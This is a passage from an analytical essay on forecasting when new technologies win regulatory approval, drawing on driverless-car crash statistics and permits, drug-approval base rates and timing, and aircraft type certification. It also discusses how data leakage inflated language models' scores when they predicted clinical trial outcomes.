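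A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. This assumes that nobody dies during the test. With one death, the test needs about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate is that precise only after about 96 deaths. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

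Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so measuring how often driverless cars injure people takes far fewer miles than measuring how often they kill. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that they match the human injury rate, and 161 million miles to show a 20% improvement on it.

The figure of 275 million miles is less certain than it looks, for three reasons. The first is that the death rate varies by place. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, describes a Waymo study of the 50 most populous American urban areas in which human drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A national average overstates the risk in Boston about threefold and understates it in Memphis by about as much. Adjusting the formula in the same proportions raises the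 requirement to roughly 825 million miles for Boston and lowers it to about 90 million for Memphis.

The formula also assumes that the car stays the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but notes that it assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo changes its software often, so on a strict reading each new version starts again from zero miles. The company instead pools the miles of all its versions, as researchers have long done with other safety technologies. Pooling is reasonable if each version is at least as good as the last, but it would hide a bad update for some time.

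Matching the average human driver is only one possible safety standard. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that cars allowed on the road early may improve faster and save more lives overall, but that a crash by a car that isn't quite ready could anger the public enough to stop the industry.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety before release by test-driving alone. They recommended simulation and pilot projects, along with regulation designed to change as evidence comes in. For a forecaster, this means the capability threshold is partly a judgement, so nobody could have looked up the day Waymo's cars passed it.

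### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) was the first study of driverless cars to reach statistical conclusions about serious injuries. It used 56.7 million miles of driving up to January 2025, more than four years after Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Waymo's researchers compared the crashes that the company must report to federal regulators with police-reported crashes in the same counties. They adjusted for the time of day because Waymo does a much larger share of its driving late at night than human drivers do, and human crash rates are far higher at those hours.

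| Crashes per mile involving | Difference from human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 77% to 88% fewer |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 86% fewer | 80% to 93% fewer |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% fewer | 78% to 100% fewer |

Even the smallest reduction in each interval is more than three quarters. Without the adjustment for place and time, the human crash rate would have been lower, and Waymo's advantage would have looked smaller.

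The researchers work for Waymo, so independent work matters. IIHS studied crashes from 2021 to 2024, counting only those that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall, and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The two studies' results are close for injuries but differ more for minor crashes, where the result depends on which ones the researchers think a person would have reported.

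The safety evidence still has gaps. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, so beating their average is a weaker achievement than beating a careful driver. Other companies don't publish how many driverless miles they drive, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of them. The strong evidence covers only Waymo and may not apply to Zoox or Tesla.

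Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to reach a conclusion about deaths. Its 271.3 million miles almost equal Kalra and Paddock's figure, but that figure requires a record without deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so this death counts and the easier, zero-death test no longer applies.

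Waymo, however, drove about 16 million driverless miles a month between October 2025 and June 2026. At that rate, it covers in six weeks what Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would drive in a year. Commercial growth adds miles, so the faster a company grows, the sooner it can show that it was safe enough to approve.

### Remote staff

Waymo's cars sometimes wait for an answer from remote staff, as many did during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Because the passenger service relies on both, the capability threshold is better applied to the car and the remote staff together than to the car alone.

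Since 2018, California has required companies that want to test cars without a driver to certify that the cars have a communication link to a remote operator. Waymo says that remote help has been part of its design from the beginning and is one reason it could expand safely. It also says an independent auditor found that its remote-help programme follows industry best practice.

Remote help makes capability a matter of degree that changes with circumstances. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one 30-second answer an hour. If the questions come at random, about eight people are busy at any moment. If something like a power cut makes every car ask within the same five minutes, the company would need 100 people to answer them all in that time. A service can work well for months with a small staff and then fail when all the cars have the same problem at once. Crash rates would barely reflect this failure,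 because a car that has stopped to wait for an answer usually doesn't hit anything.

A forecaster needs to write down whether a launch with remote help counts, because the answer changes the launch date by years. This doesn't require settling Brooks's objection to remote help.

### Permits that grow, shrink and disappear

Cruise's experience in San Francisco shows that regulatory approval can come in stages. Its first permit for paid driverless rides, issued in June 2022, allowed up to 30 cars in part of the city, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog. On 10 August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

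On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and tried to pull over with her underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe and that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash.

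The August vote treated Cruise and Waymo alike, although their crash records already differed. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares crashes per million miles in San Francisco and finds a higher rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's. The commission had little evidence, because Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles and Cruise about three quarters of a million. A forecast based on crash rates alone would still have missed part of the risk to Cruise's permit, which it lost over its honesty as well as its driving.

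Even a permissive state can suspend testing. In December 2016 Uber refused to apply for a test permit in California. The state revoked its cars' registrations, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona. In March 2018 one of its test cars, with an operator behind the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's tests within days.

Companies also restrict their driverless cars on their own. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), by July 2026 Waymo had recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway driving after some of them drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow down or stop for school buses. Waymo could have a far better injury record than human drivers and still not be ready for every kind of road.

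A threshold model that treats approval as permanent will therefore overstate later adoption. Adding a second hazard, for the chance each year that the permit is lost, would fix this, but there is very little data to estimate it from. Companies have held permits for paid driverless rides in San Francisco for about 4.7 years in total, counting Cruise until its suspension and Waymo until now, and California has suspended one, which gives a hazard of about 0.2 a year. That estimate is almost useless on its own, because its 95% confidence interval runs from one suspension in nearly 200 years to more than one a year.

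### Federal rules for cars without steering wheels

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for how vehicles are built, and carmakers certify for themselves that they comply. Many of those standards assume a human driver, which is a problem for companies that want to leave out the pedals and the steering wheel. The standards never held Waymo back in the same way, because it adapts ordinary cars that already meet them.

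Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel and four seats facing inwards. It certified the vehicle itself in 2022, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was entitled to. In August 2025 the agency settled the matter by exempting Zoox's vehicles for demonstrations, which let the company give free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. On 30 July 2026 the agency granted the exemption Zoox needed to charge for rides, though state and local authorities must also agree. The federal government no longer prevents Zoox from launching, but it still limits the fleet. The Associated Press reported that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles over two years, which is three months of production if Amazon reaches the 10,000 a year it eventually hopes to build.

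Tesla took the other route, telling NHTSA that its Cybercabs, which have no pedals, steering wheel or mirrors, met every applicable standard. On 3 September 2026 it began carrying paying passengers in a small number of them in Austin, and the agency opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and says the inquiry covers the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to such a car. Tesla has since answered the agency's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported in November that the public version of its answers contains no information.

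Stan (2026) writes in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Zoox asked for permission and got it, while Tesla declared that it needed none. For a forecaster, the two approaches differ in when the regulator can stop the company. Zoox faced its main risk before it could charge anyone. Tesla started at once and faces its risk now, since a finding against it could force it to change the cars or ask for an exemption, possibly with a limit like Zoox's.

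NHTSA may remove the problem by changing the standards. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal, though only for vehicles built exclusively for autonomous driving (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). The proposal was still pending at the end of July. It is one of eight changes the agency has begun, others of which concern windscreen wipers, lights and mirrors. For a forecaster, a proposal only raises the chance of a rule. When NHTSA opened the Tesla inquiry, it said that the existing standards would stay in force until it had finished (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*).

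The agency is also developing tests for how a driverless car behaves on the road. Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, told Bloomberg that the aim is a standard objective enough for a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle meets it. Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. If they do, the United States will have its first written capability threshold for driverless cars, and forecasters will be able to compare measured performance with it instead of guessing what a company or an official considers good enough.

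### Do regulators just follow the technology?

A good objection to treating the technology and the permit as separate conditions is that regulators respond to how the cars perform. California suspended Cruise because of what one of its cars did, Arizona stopped Uber after a death, and NHTSA began work on driving tests after a series of mishaps. If officials approve cars when they are good and stop them when they are bad, then the permit mostly reflects the technology, and it makes little sense to ask which of the two held the cars back.

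The objection is largely right about California, where companies must submit evidence and officials can change their minds, so the date of a permit partly reflects how good the cars were. It is much weaker against the Arizona and Texas comparison. Ducey and the Texas legislature hoped to attract companies, and they opened their states to driverless cars before anyone had a working service. That timing helps separate the regulatory condition from the technical one.

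Not all regulators respond to the evidence. New York's governor dropped the plan for a limited service outside the city when Waymo already had strong results from more than 100 million miles. Votes in a state legislature can depend on taxi drivers' jobs, other business before the session ends, or who chairs a committee. Better driving would help in New York, but nobody knows how much.

A forecast depends heavily on how closely the state's approval is tied to whether the cars are good enough. Suppose there's a 60% chance that the cars will be good enough for some city by 2028 and a 50% chance that the state will have approved them by then. The chance of both is 30% if the two are unrelated, but 50% if the state approves only cars that are good enough. The link also affects how much a forecast should change after bad news. A serious crash in San Francisco should lower the estimate more for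 a state whose agency reviews safety evidence than for one whose law forbids the cars, since the second was unlikely to allow them soon anyway.

New York would be a useful test if its law changed. If Waymo then opened a driverless service there within a few months, the permit had probably been holding the service back for some time. If it kept operators in its cars for two or three more years, as it did in Phoenix, the cars had not been ready, even though the law had seemed to be the obstacle.

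## What do drug approvals show about forecasting a yes-or-no decision?

Regulators have issued too few permits for driverless cars for anyone to estimate the odds of the next one. Drugs are much better documented because thousands have gone through the same steps towards approval by the same regulator. In 2025, companies completed or reached the main goals of 4,364 drug trials, according to Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials 2025* (2026). Citeline sells data on drug development, and many of the usual base rates come from its databases.

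### From the first trial to the regulator's decision

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first tests it on people in three phases. Phase 1 trials mainly check that the drug is safe. Phase 2 trials look for evidence that it works against a particular disease. Phase 3 trials test it on more people and compare it with existing treatments. If the results are good enough, the company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to approve the drug for sale. The trials test whether the drug has reached a capability threshold, and the FDA's decision is the regulatory approval step.

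In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, a white paper for Citeline, Chancellor (2024) calculated pass rates from 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023. A programme is one drug tested for one disease. Applying those rates to 1,000 programmes entering Phase 1 gives the following.

| Step | Share that pass | Programmes left | Programmes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 473 | 527 |
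| Phase 2 | 28.0% | 132 | 341 |
| Phase 3 | 55.0% | 73 | 59 |
| FDA review | 91.8% | 67 | 6 |

Multiplying the four rates gives the overall chance of approval, 6.7%. Of every 1,000 programmes, 933 fail, but only six of those fail at the FDA. Nearly all the rest fail because of something the company learns from its own trials, usually that the drug is unsafe or doesn't work well enough. Biology accounts for about 77% of reported failures, according to *Six decades of evidence*. Companies also drop drugs that work but wouldn't sell.

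The FDA has more influence than those six refusals suggest. Companies know roughly what evidence it wants, design their trials to produce it, and rarely file when a trial has gone badly. If the agency accepted weaker evidence, more drugs would get through Phase 3, but the approval rate for filed drugs might hardly change. Relying on the 91.8% alone would therefore lead a forecaster to underestimate how much the regulator's standards matter.

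### Choosing a base rate

Published drug success rates differ by a factor of two even when they cover the same years. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used records of 21,143 compounds from 2000 to 2015 and found that 13.8% of programmes entering Phase 1 reached approval.

They got that figure by tracing each drug programme through its phases. If a drug had records for Phase 1 and Phase 3 but none for Phase 2, they assumed it had passed Phase 2 and the record was missing. The more common method calculates a pass rate for each phase from the trials on record, then multiplies the rates. On the same data it gives 6.9%, because it leaves out successes that have no record.

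| Disease area | Traced programme by programme, 2000–2015 (Wong and colleagues) | Phase rates multiplied, 2005–2015 (Wong and colleagues) | Phase rates multiplied, 2014–2023 (Chancellor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 3.4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| Autoimmune disease | 15.1% | 6.3% | 9.3% |
| Infectious disease | 25.2% | 10.5% | 8.4% |
| Heart and circulation | 25.5% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Eye disease | 32.6% | 13.5% | 11.2% |
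| All diseases | 13.8% | 5.7% | 6.7% |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison over time, although they come from different databases that may classify diseases differently. The overall rate hardly changes between them. Most of the difference between Wong and colleagues' 13.8% and Chancellor's 6.7% comes from how they counted, so comparing those two figures would wrongly suggest that drug development had become half as successful.

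Disease matters even more. Vaccines for infectious diseases succeeded 33.4% of the time when Wong and colleagues traced them programme by programme, about ten times as often as cancer drugs. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) found that the ratio of FDA-approved drugs to drugs entering Phase 1 averaged 14.3%, with individual companies ranging from 8% to 23%. They counted a drug as a success once it won its first approval, so their figure should be higher than one that scores every disease separately.

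Readers who want Wong and colleagues' rates for Phase 2 alone need the corrected tables, because an Excel formatting problem put wrong numbers in the original ones (Wong, Siah and Lo, *Corrigendum*, 2018).

The base rate for drug approval has been fairly steady. *Six decades of evidence* reports that about 80% to 91% of drugs entering trials have failed in every period since the 1960s, despite enormous changes in biology and medicine. The rates for single phases have changed more. Chancellor reports that over 75% of programmes passed Phase 1 in 2006 to 2008, but under 40% did in 2021 to 2023. Companies now look for early signs that a drug works during Phase 1, and stop more of the weak ones there. A forecaster should therefore take all the phase rates from the same period. Combining the old Phase 1 rate with newer rates for the later steps gives a success rate of 10.6%, compared with 6.7%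 when all the rates are new.

Base rates are most useful for forecasting totals. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) applies historic success rates to the drugs now in late-stage trials and forecasts 70 to 80 new drug launches a year worldwide over the next five years, compared with 79 in 2025. Suppose 150 drugs come up for a decision in a year and each has an even chance of approval. The expected number of approvals is 75, with a standard deviation of about six if the decisions are independent. For any one of those drugs, the same base rate gives a 50% chance, which is correct but of little help to the company that owns it.

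### When the decision comes

Companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency commits to deadlines called *goal dates*. According to Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*, the goal for a new drug is to act within 12 months of receiving the application, or eight months if the drug qualifies for priority review. The FDA can add three months if the company makes a major amendment. If the FDA rejects the drug and the company resubmits with significant new data, the goal for the new review is six months.

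The agency mostly keeps to these dates. Its drug centre met its goals 96% of the time in 2025, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* reports a median of 11.7 months from submission to approval in 2024.

A goal date sets when the FDA will decide on a drug but doesn't guarantee approval. In the first round of review, the FDA approved 68% of standard applications and 76% of priority applications filed in fiscal year 2024. For applications filed a year earlier, the rates were 56% and 77%.

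RAPS gives a higher figure, 85%, for drugs approved in the first round in 2025. That is a share of the drugs the FDA approved that year, so it leaves out every application that failed. A forecaster with a newly filed application needs the share of all filings that were approved in the first round, which is lower. Chancellor's 91.8% is higher than both, presumably because it includes drugs that succeeded on a later attempt.

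For a standard application, a sensible forecast therefore puts about two thirds of the probability at around month 12, most of the rest a year or more later, and about 8% on never. A constant hazard that gives a 68% chance of approval within a year would also give a 43% chance within six months, but the real chance of approval that early is close to zero.

For a drug entering Phase 2, the trials make the launch date uncertain by years, while the review makes it uncertain by months. Wong and colleagues found median durations of 1.6 years for a Phase 1 trial, 2.9 for Phase 2 and 3.8 for Phase 3. The phases added up to 5.9 to 7.2 years for most diseases and 13.1 for cancer. Gaps between trials add more time, and IQVIA (2026) puts the median for all of clinical development at ten years in 2025.

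### From Phase 2 to expected sales

Drug companies and their investors already use threshold models routinely. They estimate a drug's sales if the regulator approves it, which is a conditional forecast, and multiply that estimate by the chance of approval.

At Chancellor's rates, a drug about to enter Phase 2 has a 14.1% chance of approval (0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918). Suppose its sales would peak at $600 million a year, close to the $598 million that Deloitte gives as the average forecast for drugs in the late-stage pipelines of 20 large companies in 2025. That average may already include a discount for the risk of failure, in which case an approved drug would sell more.

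| Stage the drug has reached | Chance of approval | Expected peak sales |
|---|---|---|
| Entering Phase 2 | 14.1% | $85 million |
| Entering Phase 3 | 50.5% | $303 million |
| Application filed | 91.8% | $551 million |
| Approved | 100% | $600 million |

Of all the steps, the Phase 2 result has the largest proportional effect on a drug's expected sales. A pass multiplies them by 3.6, while FDA approval multiplies them by less than 1.1. Most of the uncertainty about approval is gone by the time the FDA decides, though news coverage tends to concentrate on that decision.

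The table leaves out time. The median trial lengths, plus six months to prepare the application and a year for the review, put launch a little over eight years away, not counting any gaps between trials. After launch, drugs take about three years on average to reach half of their peak sales, according to L.E.K. Consulting. In the eleventh year from now, this drug would probably have no sales, but in the 14% of cases where the FDA approves it, it might be selling $300 million.

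### Can anyone tell which drugs will succeed?

A forecaster who knows only the base rates can get a good Brier score, because most outcomes go one way. Giving 92% to every filed application would earn an average score of about 0.08, and giving 14% to every drug entering Phase 2 would earn about 0.12. To see whether a forecaster can tell which drugs are more likely to succeed, researchers use the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the forecaster ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

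Cancer specialists do badly by this measure. In one test, 137 oncologists each estimated the chances of success for five ongoing randomised trials in their own speciality. Their average estimate of 34% was close to the 40% of trials that succeeded. But their individual AUC was 0.52, and pooling their answers lowered it to 0.43. Their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. An algorithm that used past success rates scored 0.19. The sample of trials was small, so the exact figures could easily have been different, but there is little sign that expertise in treating a cancer helps in predicting which new treatment will work.

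Statistical models did better than the oncologists, partly because the models could use trial results to predict the remaining steps, whereas the oncologists had to guess what a running trial would find. Lo, Siah and Wong (2017), in *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals*, trained models on several thousand drug-disease pairs from 2003 to 2015. The models reached an AUC of 0.78 in predicting approval from Phase 2 data and 0.81 from Phase 3 data. The most useful inputs included the trials' results, how fast they recruited patients, whether the FDA had already approved the drug for another use, and the company's record. Siah, Kelley and colleagues (2021) report in *Predicting drug approvals* that two teams in a later contest improved on the 0.78, with scores of 0.88 and 0.84.

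Language models appeared to do even better until someone checked how they made their predictions. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four of them whether 675 Phase 3 cancer trials had run to completion. Completion doesn't show whether the drug worked. In Fezzi's larger dataset, lack of effect was a cited reason for only 16% of stopped trials, and trouble enrolling patients for 28%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an AUC of 0.92.

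One problem was that when a trial ends, the public registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who enrolled. Trials that stop early have fewer patients, so this number partly reveals the answer. The other problem was that the models had learned about many of the trials during training. Even after Fezzi removed the title, enrolment and registry number from each record, Claude returned the exact registry number for 69% of them.

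Fezzi then used 136 other trials that the registry had not listed as completed or stopped until after 1 December 2025, the training cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Claude's AUC fell to 0.72 and GPT-5.5's to 0.65, while Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash were not clearly better than guessing. Claude's cutoff was June 2026, so its training data could have included some of these outcomes. On the 43 trials that ended after that cutoff, Claude's AUC was 0.82, but only nine of them had stopped, which is too few to conclude much.

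Fezzi's findings matter for testing an AI forecaster on past approvals of any kind. A language model's training data may include the outcomes, so the safe test uses only decisions made after its training ended, and most fields have very few of those.

### Sales after approval

Approval settles whether a company may sell a drug, but forecasts of how much it will sell are still poor. Researchers at McKinsey compared 1,700 forecasts by stock-market analysts with the actual peak sales of 260 drugs launched between 2002 and 2011. Fierce Pharma reports that the forecasts were off by 71% a year before launch, 58% at launch and 45% six years after launch. More than 60% of the forecasts were over 40% too high or too low.

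The median forecast was within about 4% of actual peak sales, so the analysts were not consistently optimistic or pessimistic. Like the oncologists, they were roughly right on average but wrong about individual cases. Their forecasts for follow-on drugs were no better than those for the first drug of a type, even though they had an earlier drug to learn from. Drug companies may forecast better than these bank and brokerage analysts, but they seldom publish their forecasts, so this is hard to check.

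Later studies found a similar spread. In a Deloitte study of novel drugs that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2017, 36% fell short of expectations in their first year and 26% far exceeded them. L.E.K. Consulting found that only half of launches met or beat analysts' forecasts. One fifth of the drugs it studied reached $1 billion in American sales and more than half never reached $250 million, according to Fierce Pharma's *Failure to launch?*.

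These errors are large enough to change the worked example. Suppose that half of approved drugs peak at $100 million a year, 30% at $500 million and 20% at $2 billion. These amounts are invented, but they roughly fit L.E.K.'s shares and average $600 million. The best single forecast for the drug entering Phase 2 is still $85 million. Learning whether the FDA would approve the drug would remove only 37% of the expected squared error. The other 63% comes from not knowing how well an approved drug would sell, even though the drug has a six-in-seven chance of never reaching the market.

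In this example, two thirds of expected sales also come from the less than 3% chance that the drug gets approved and becomes a $2 billion product. Real pipelines are similarly lopsided. Deloitte projects that about 9% of late-stage drugs will bring in around 70% of peak sales, after allowing for the risk of failure.

Drug sales are hard to forecast partly because approvals continue to affect them after launch. Analysts were more likely to underestimate sales of cancer drugs, and the McKinsey researchers thought this might be because the drugs were later approved for other cancers. Each new approval adds a group of patients that the original forecast may have left out. A rival drug can take patients away just as suddenly. A smooth curve fitted to the first few years of sales would miss both changes, which may be why six years of data helped so little.

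### A drug found with AI

Drugs found with the help of AI face the same steps as any others. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring. The company used AI to find the drug and calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

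Base rates suggest a longer wait and an uncertain approval. The median Phase 3 trial takes 3.8 years. With six months to prepare the application and a standard FDA review, a drug that started Phase 3 in September 2026 would reach the market around the start of 2032. Trials outside cancer tend to be shorter, and a priority review would save four months, so the investigator's estimate is possible but would require most things to go right. The average drug entering Phase 3 has about a 50% chance of approval. Rentosertib's chance could well be lower, since respiratory drugs have the lowest overall success rate of any area Chancellor lists, at 4.5%.

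So far, the evidence for raising a drug's odds of approval because AI found it is limited to Phase 1 and a small sample. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, writes that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed Phase 1 in the latest three-year period, substantially more than similar programmes without AI. They did about as well as the others in Phase 2, and too few have been through Phase 3 to judge. If the Phase 1 advantage is real and these drugs pass the later phases at average rates, 10.6% of them would reach the market instead of 6.7%.

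That would be a big improvement for a company starting out with twenty drugs, but it doesn't help rentosertib, which is already past Phase 1. Chancellor's history of the phases is also a reason for caution, because over 75% of the whole industry's drugs passed Phase 1 in 2006 to 2008, when companies were less inclined to stop weak drugs at that stage. Roland would reply that drugs let through too easily should fail more often in Phase 2, and the AI-enabled ones have not.

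### Where drugs stop being a good guide

An approved drug contains the same molecule that was tested in its trials, so the trial evidence stays relevant for as long as the drug is on sale. AI developers update their systems all the time and, as with Waymo's software, evidence about one version may not hold for another. After an AI system is approved, a forecaster still has to consider whether the approval will cover the next version.

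Drugs and AI systems also fail differently. When a drug fails Phase 3, the company usually gives up on that drug for that disease, so it makes sense to speak of a 45% chance that it never passes. When a driverless car falls short, its engineers improve the software and try again the following year. The 2017 forecasts of driverless cars missed by years, but several cities now have them. Drug statistics are therefore a poor basis for estimating the chance that an AI system will ever be good enough. They are more useful for estimating what happens after the evidence is complete, such as how often a regulator turns down an applicant that thinks it is ready.

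The FDA's habits may not carry over to other approval decisions. The FDA has written deadlines, decades of practice at judging one kind of evidence, and applicants who know what it expects, all of which a state legislature considering driverless taxis lacks.

Drug forecasters also have far more past cases. Chancellor's 6.7% is based on nearly 11,000 programmes, so its chance error is a fraction of a percentage point, and the main uncertainty is which group of past drugs to compare with. AI uses that need approval often have only a handful of precedents or none. If five state legislatures had voted on driverless taxis and three had approved them, the 95% confidence interval for the approval rate would run from about 15% to 95%.

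## What does aircraft certification show about forecasting a launch date?

Drug companies usually know the month in which the FDA will decide, but aircraft makers have no such date. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and it approves the design only once the maker has shown that it meets the last of a long list of requirements. Makers still promise delivery dates years ahead because airlines plan their fleets around them. Anyone can compare the promised dates with the actual ones.

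### From application to certificate

The FAA's approval of a design is called a *type certificate*. The maker applies for one, and the two sides settle which rules the aircraft must meet. If the design has a feature that the rules don't foresee, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The two sides then agree how the maker will show that the aircraft meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight. The maker does that work, and the FAA authorises some of the maker's employees to check it on the agency's behalf. When the results look good enough, FAA pilots fly the aircraft. If it meets every rule, the FAA issues the certificate. Even then, the factory needs approval, each finished aircraft needs its own certificate, and each airline needs permission to fly the type.

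A new version of an approved aircraft gets an amended certificate, as the two latest 737s did. The FAA approved the 737-7 in the third quarter of 2026 and the longer 737-10 in October, as Boeing (2026) reported with its quarterly results.

Certification ends only when the slowest item does. If 20 items remain and each independently has a 95% chance of being ready by the promised date, the chance that all 20 are ready is 36%. A maker can therefore be right to be confident about each item and still be likely to miss the date.

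### One failure in a billion hours

The permitted failure rate for equipment such as flight controls and electrical systems depends on how bad the failure would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) allows a "major" failure, which significantly reduces the margin of safety, about once in 100,000 flight hours. It allows a "hazardous" failure, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, about once in 10 million hours. A "catastrophic" failure, with multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, is limited to about once in a billion hours.

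British regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion limit for Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so they set a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all systems together. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them. The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion figure because aircraft built to it have proved acceptably safe, but it does not treat the figure as a target for the accident rate.

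Flight tests cannot demonstrate a rate as low as one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three used for driverless cars, that would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 820 years for 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day.

Aircraft makers estimate very low failure rates by combining rates they can measure. Suppose either of two computers can do a job, and each fails on average once in 100,000 hours. On a ten-hour flight, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in 100 million, which is one in a billion per flight hour. Testers can check a single computer's failure rate by running it for about 300,000 hours.

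The weak point is the assumption that the two computers fail independently. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, the aircraft will lose both about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times too often. The risk also rises if the backup can break without anyone noticing. If mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, it will be broken about 0.5% of the time on average, and the aircraft will lose both computers about once in 20 million hours.

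The FAA therefore asks for more than a calculated failure rate. It requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it expects manufacturers to search for hidden failures and for causes that could produce several failures at once. A calculated rate of one in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For complex software, the agency also relies on *development assurance*, a process in which engineers check the requirements, the design and the finished system against one another.

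This makes the threshold hard to forecast. A forecaster can plot miles between car crashes against time and extend the line, but an aircraft two years from approval has no falling catastrophe rate to plot. The forecaster can only measure how much of the proof the maker has finished.

### Twin-engine flights over the ocean

Engine shutdowns are common enough to count, and regulators used them to set a threshold that forecasters could follow. According to Boeing (2018), a 1953 rule kept twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport. On the North Atlantic, it forced them to detour towards Greenland and Iceland. The FAA later allowed longer diversions under a programme called ETOPS (extended operations). Its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) records the steps and the corresponding shutdown rates.

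A simple calculation shows why the rate matters so much. Let λ be the number of shutdowns per engine-hour and T the hours to the nearest airport. One of the two engines stops at a rate of 2λ per flight hour, and the other stops before landing with probability λT. The rate of losing both is therefore

2λ²T

Doubling the permitted diversion doubles the risk, while halving the shutdown rate cuts it to a quarter. The last column below applies the formula to an aircraft that is always at its maximum distance from an airport, so it overstates the real risk.

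| Year | Longest permitted diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Both engines lost, per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 75 minutes, Caribbean only | | |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 2007 | 240 minutes or more in some regions | 0.01 | 0.8 |

The permitted diversion time doubled between 1985 and 2007, while the estimated risk fell about twelvefold. Before ETOPS, the FAA thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve, but engines later reached 0.01 or better.

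The evidence came from ordinary flying. An aircraft and engine combination normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service, on any route, before its first approval. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, that much service produces about 12 shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. A year of flying under a 120-minute approval then made the combination eligible for a 180-minute one. Flying at each stage supplied data for the next, and the FAA had specified in writing the number the data had to reach.

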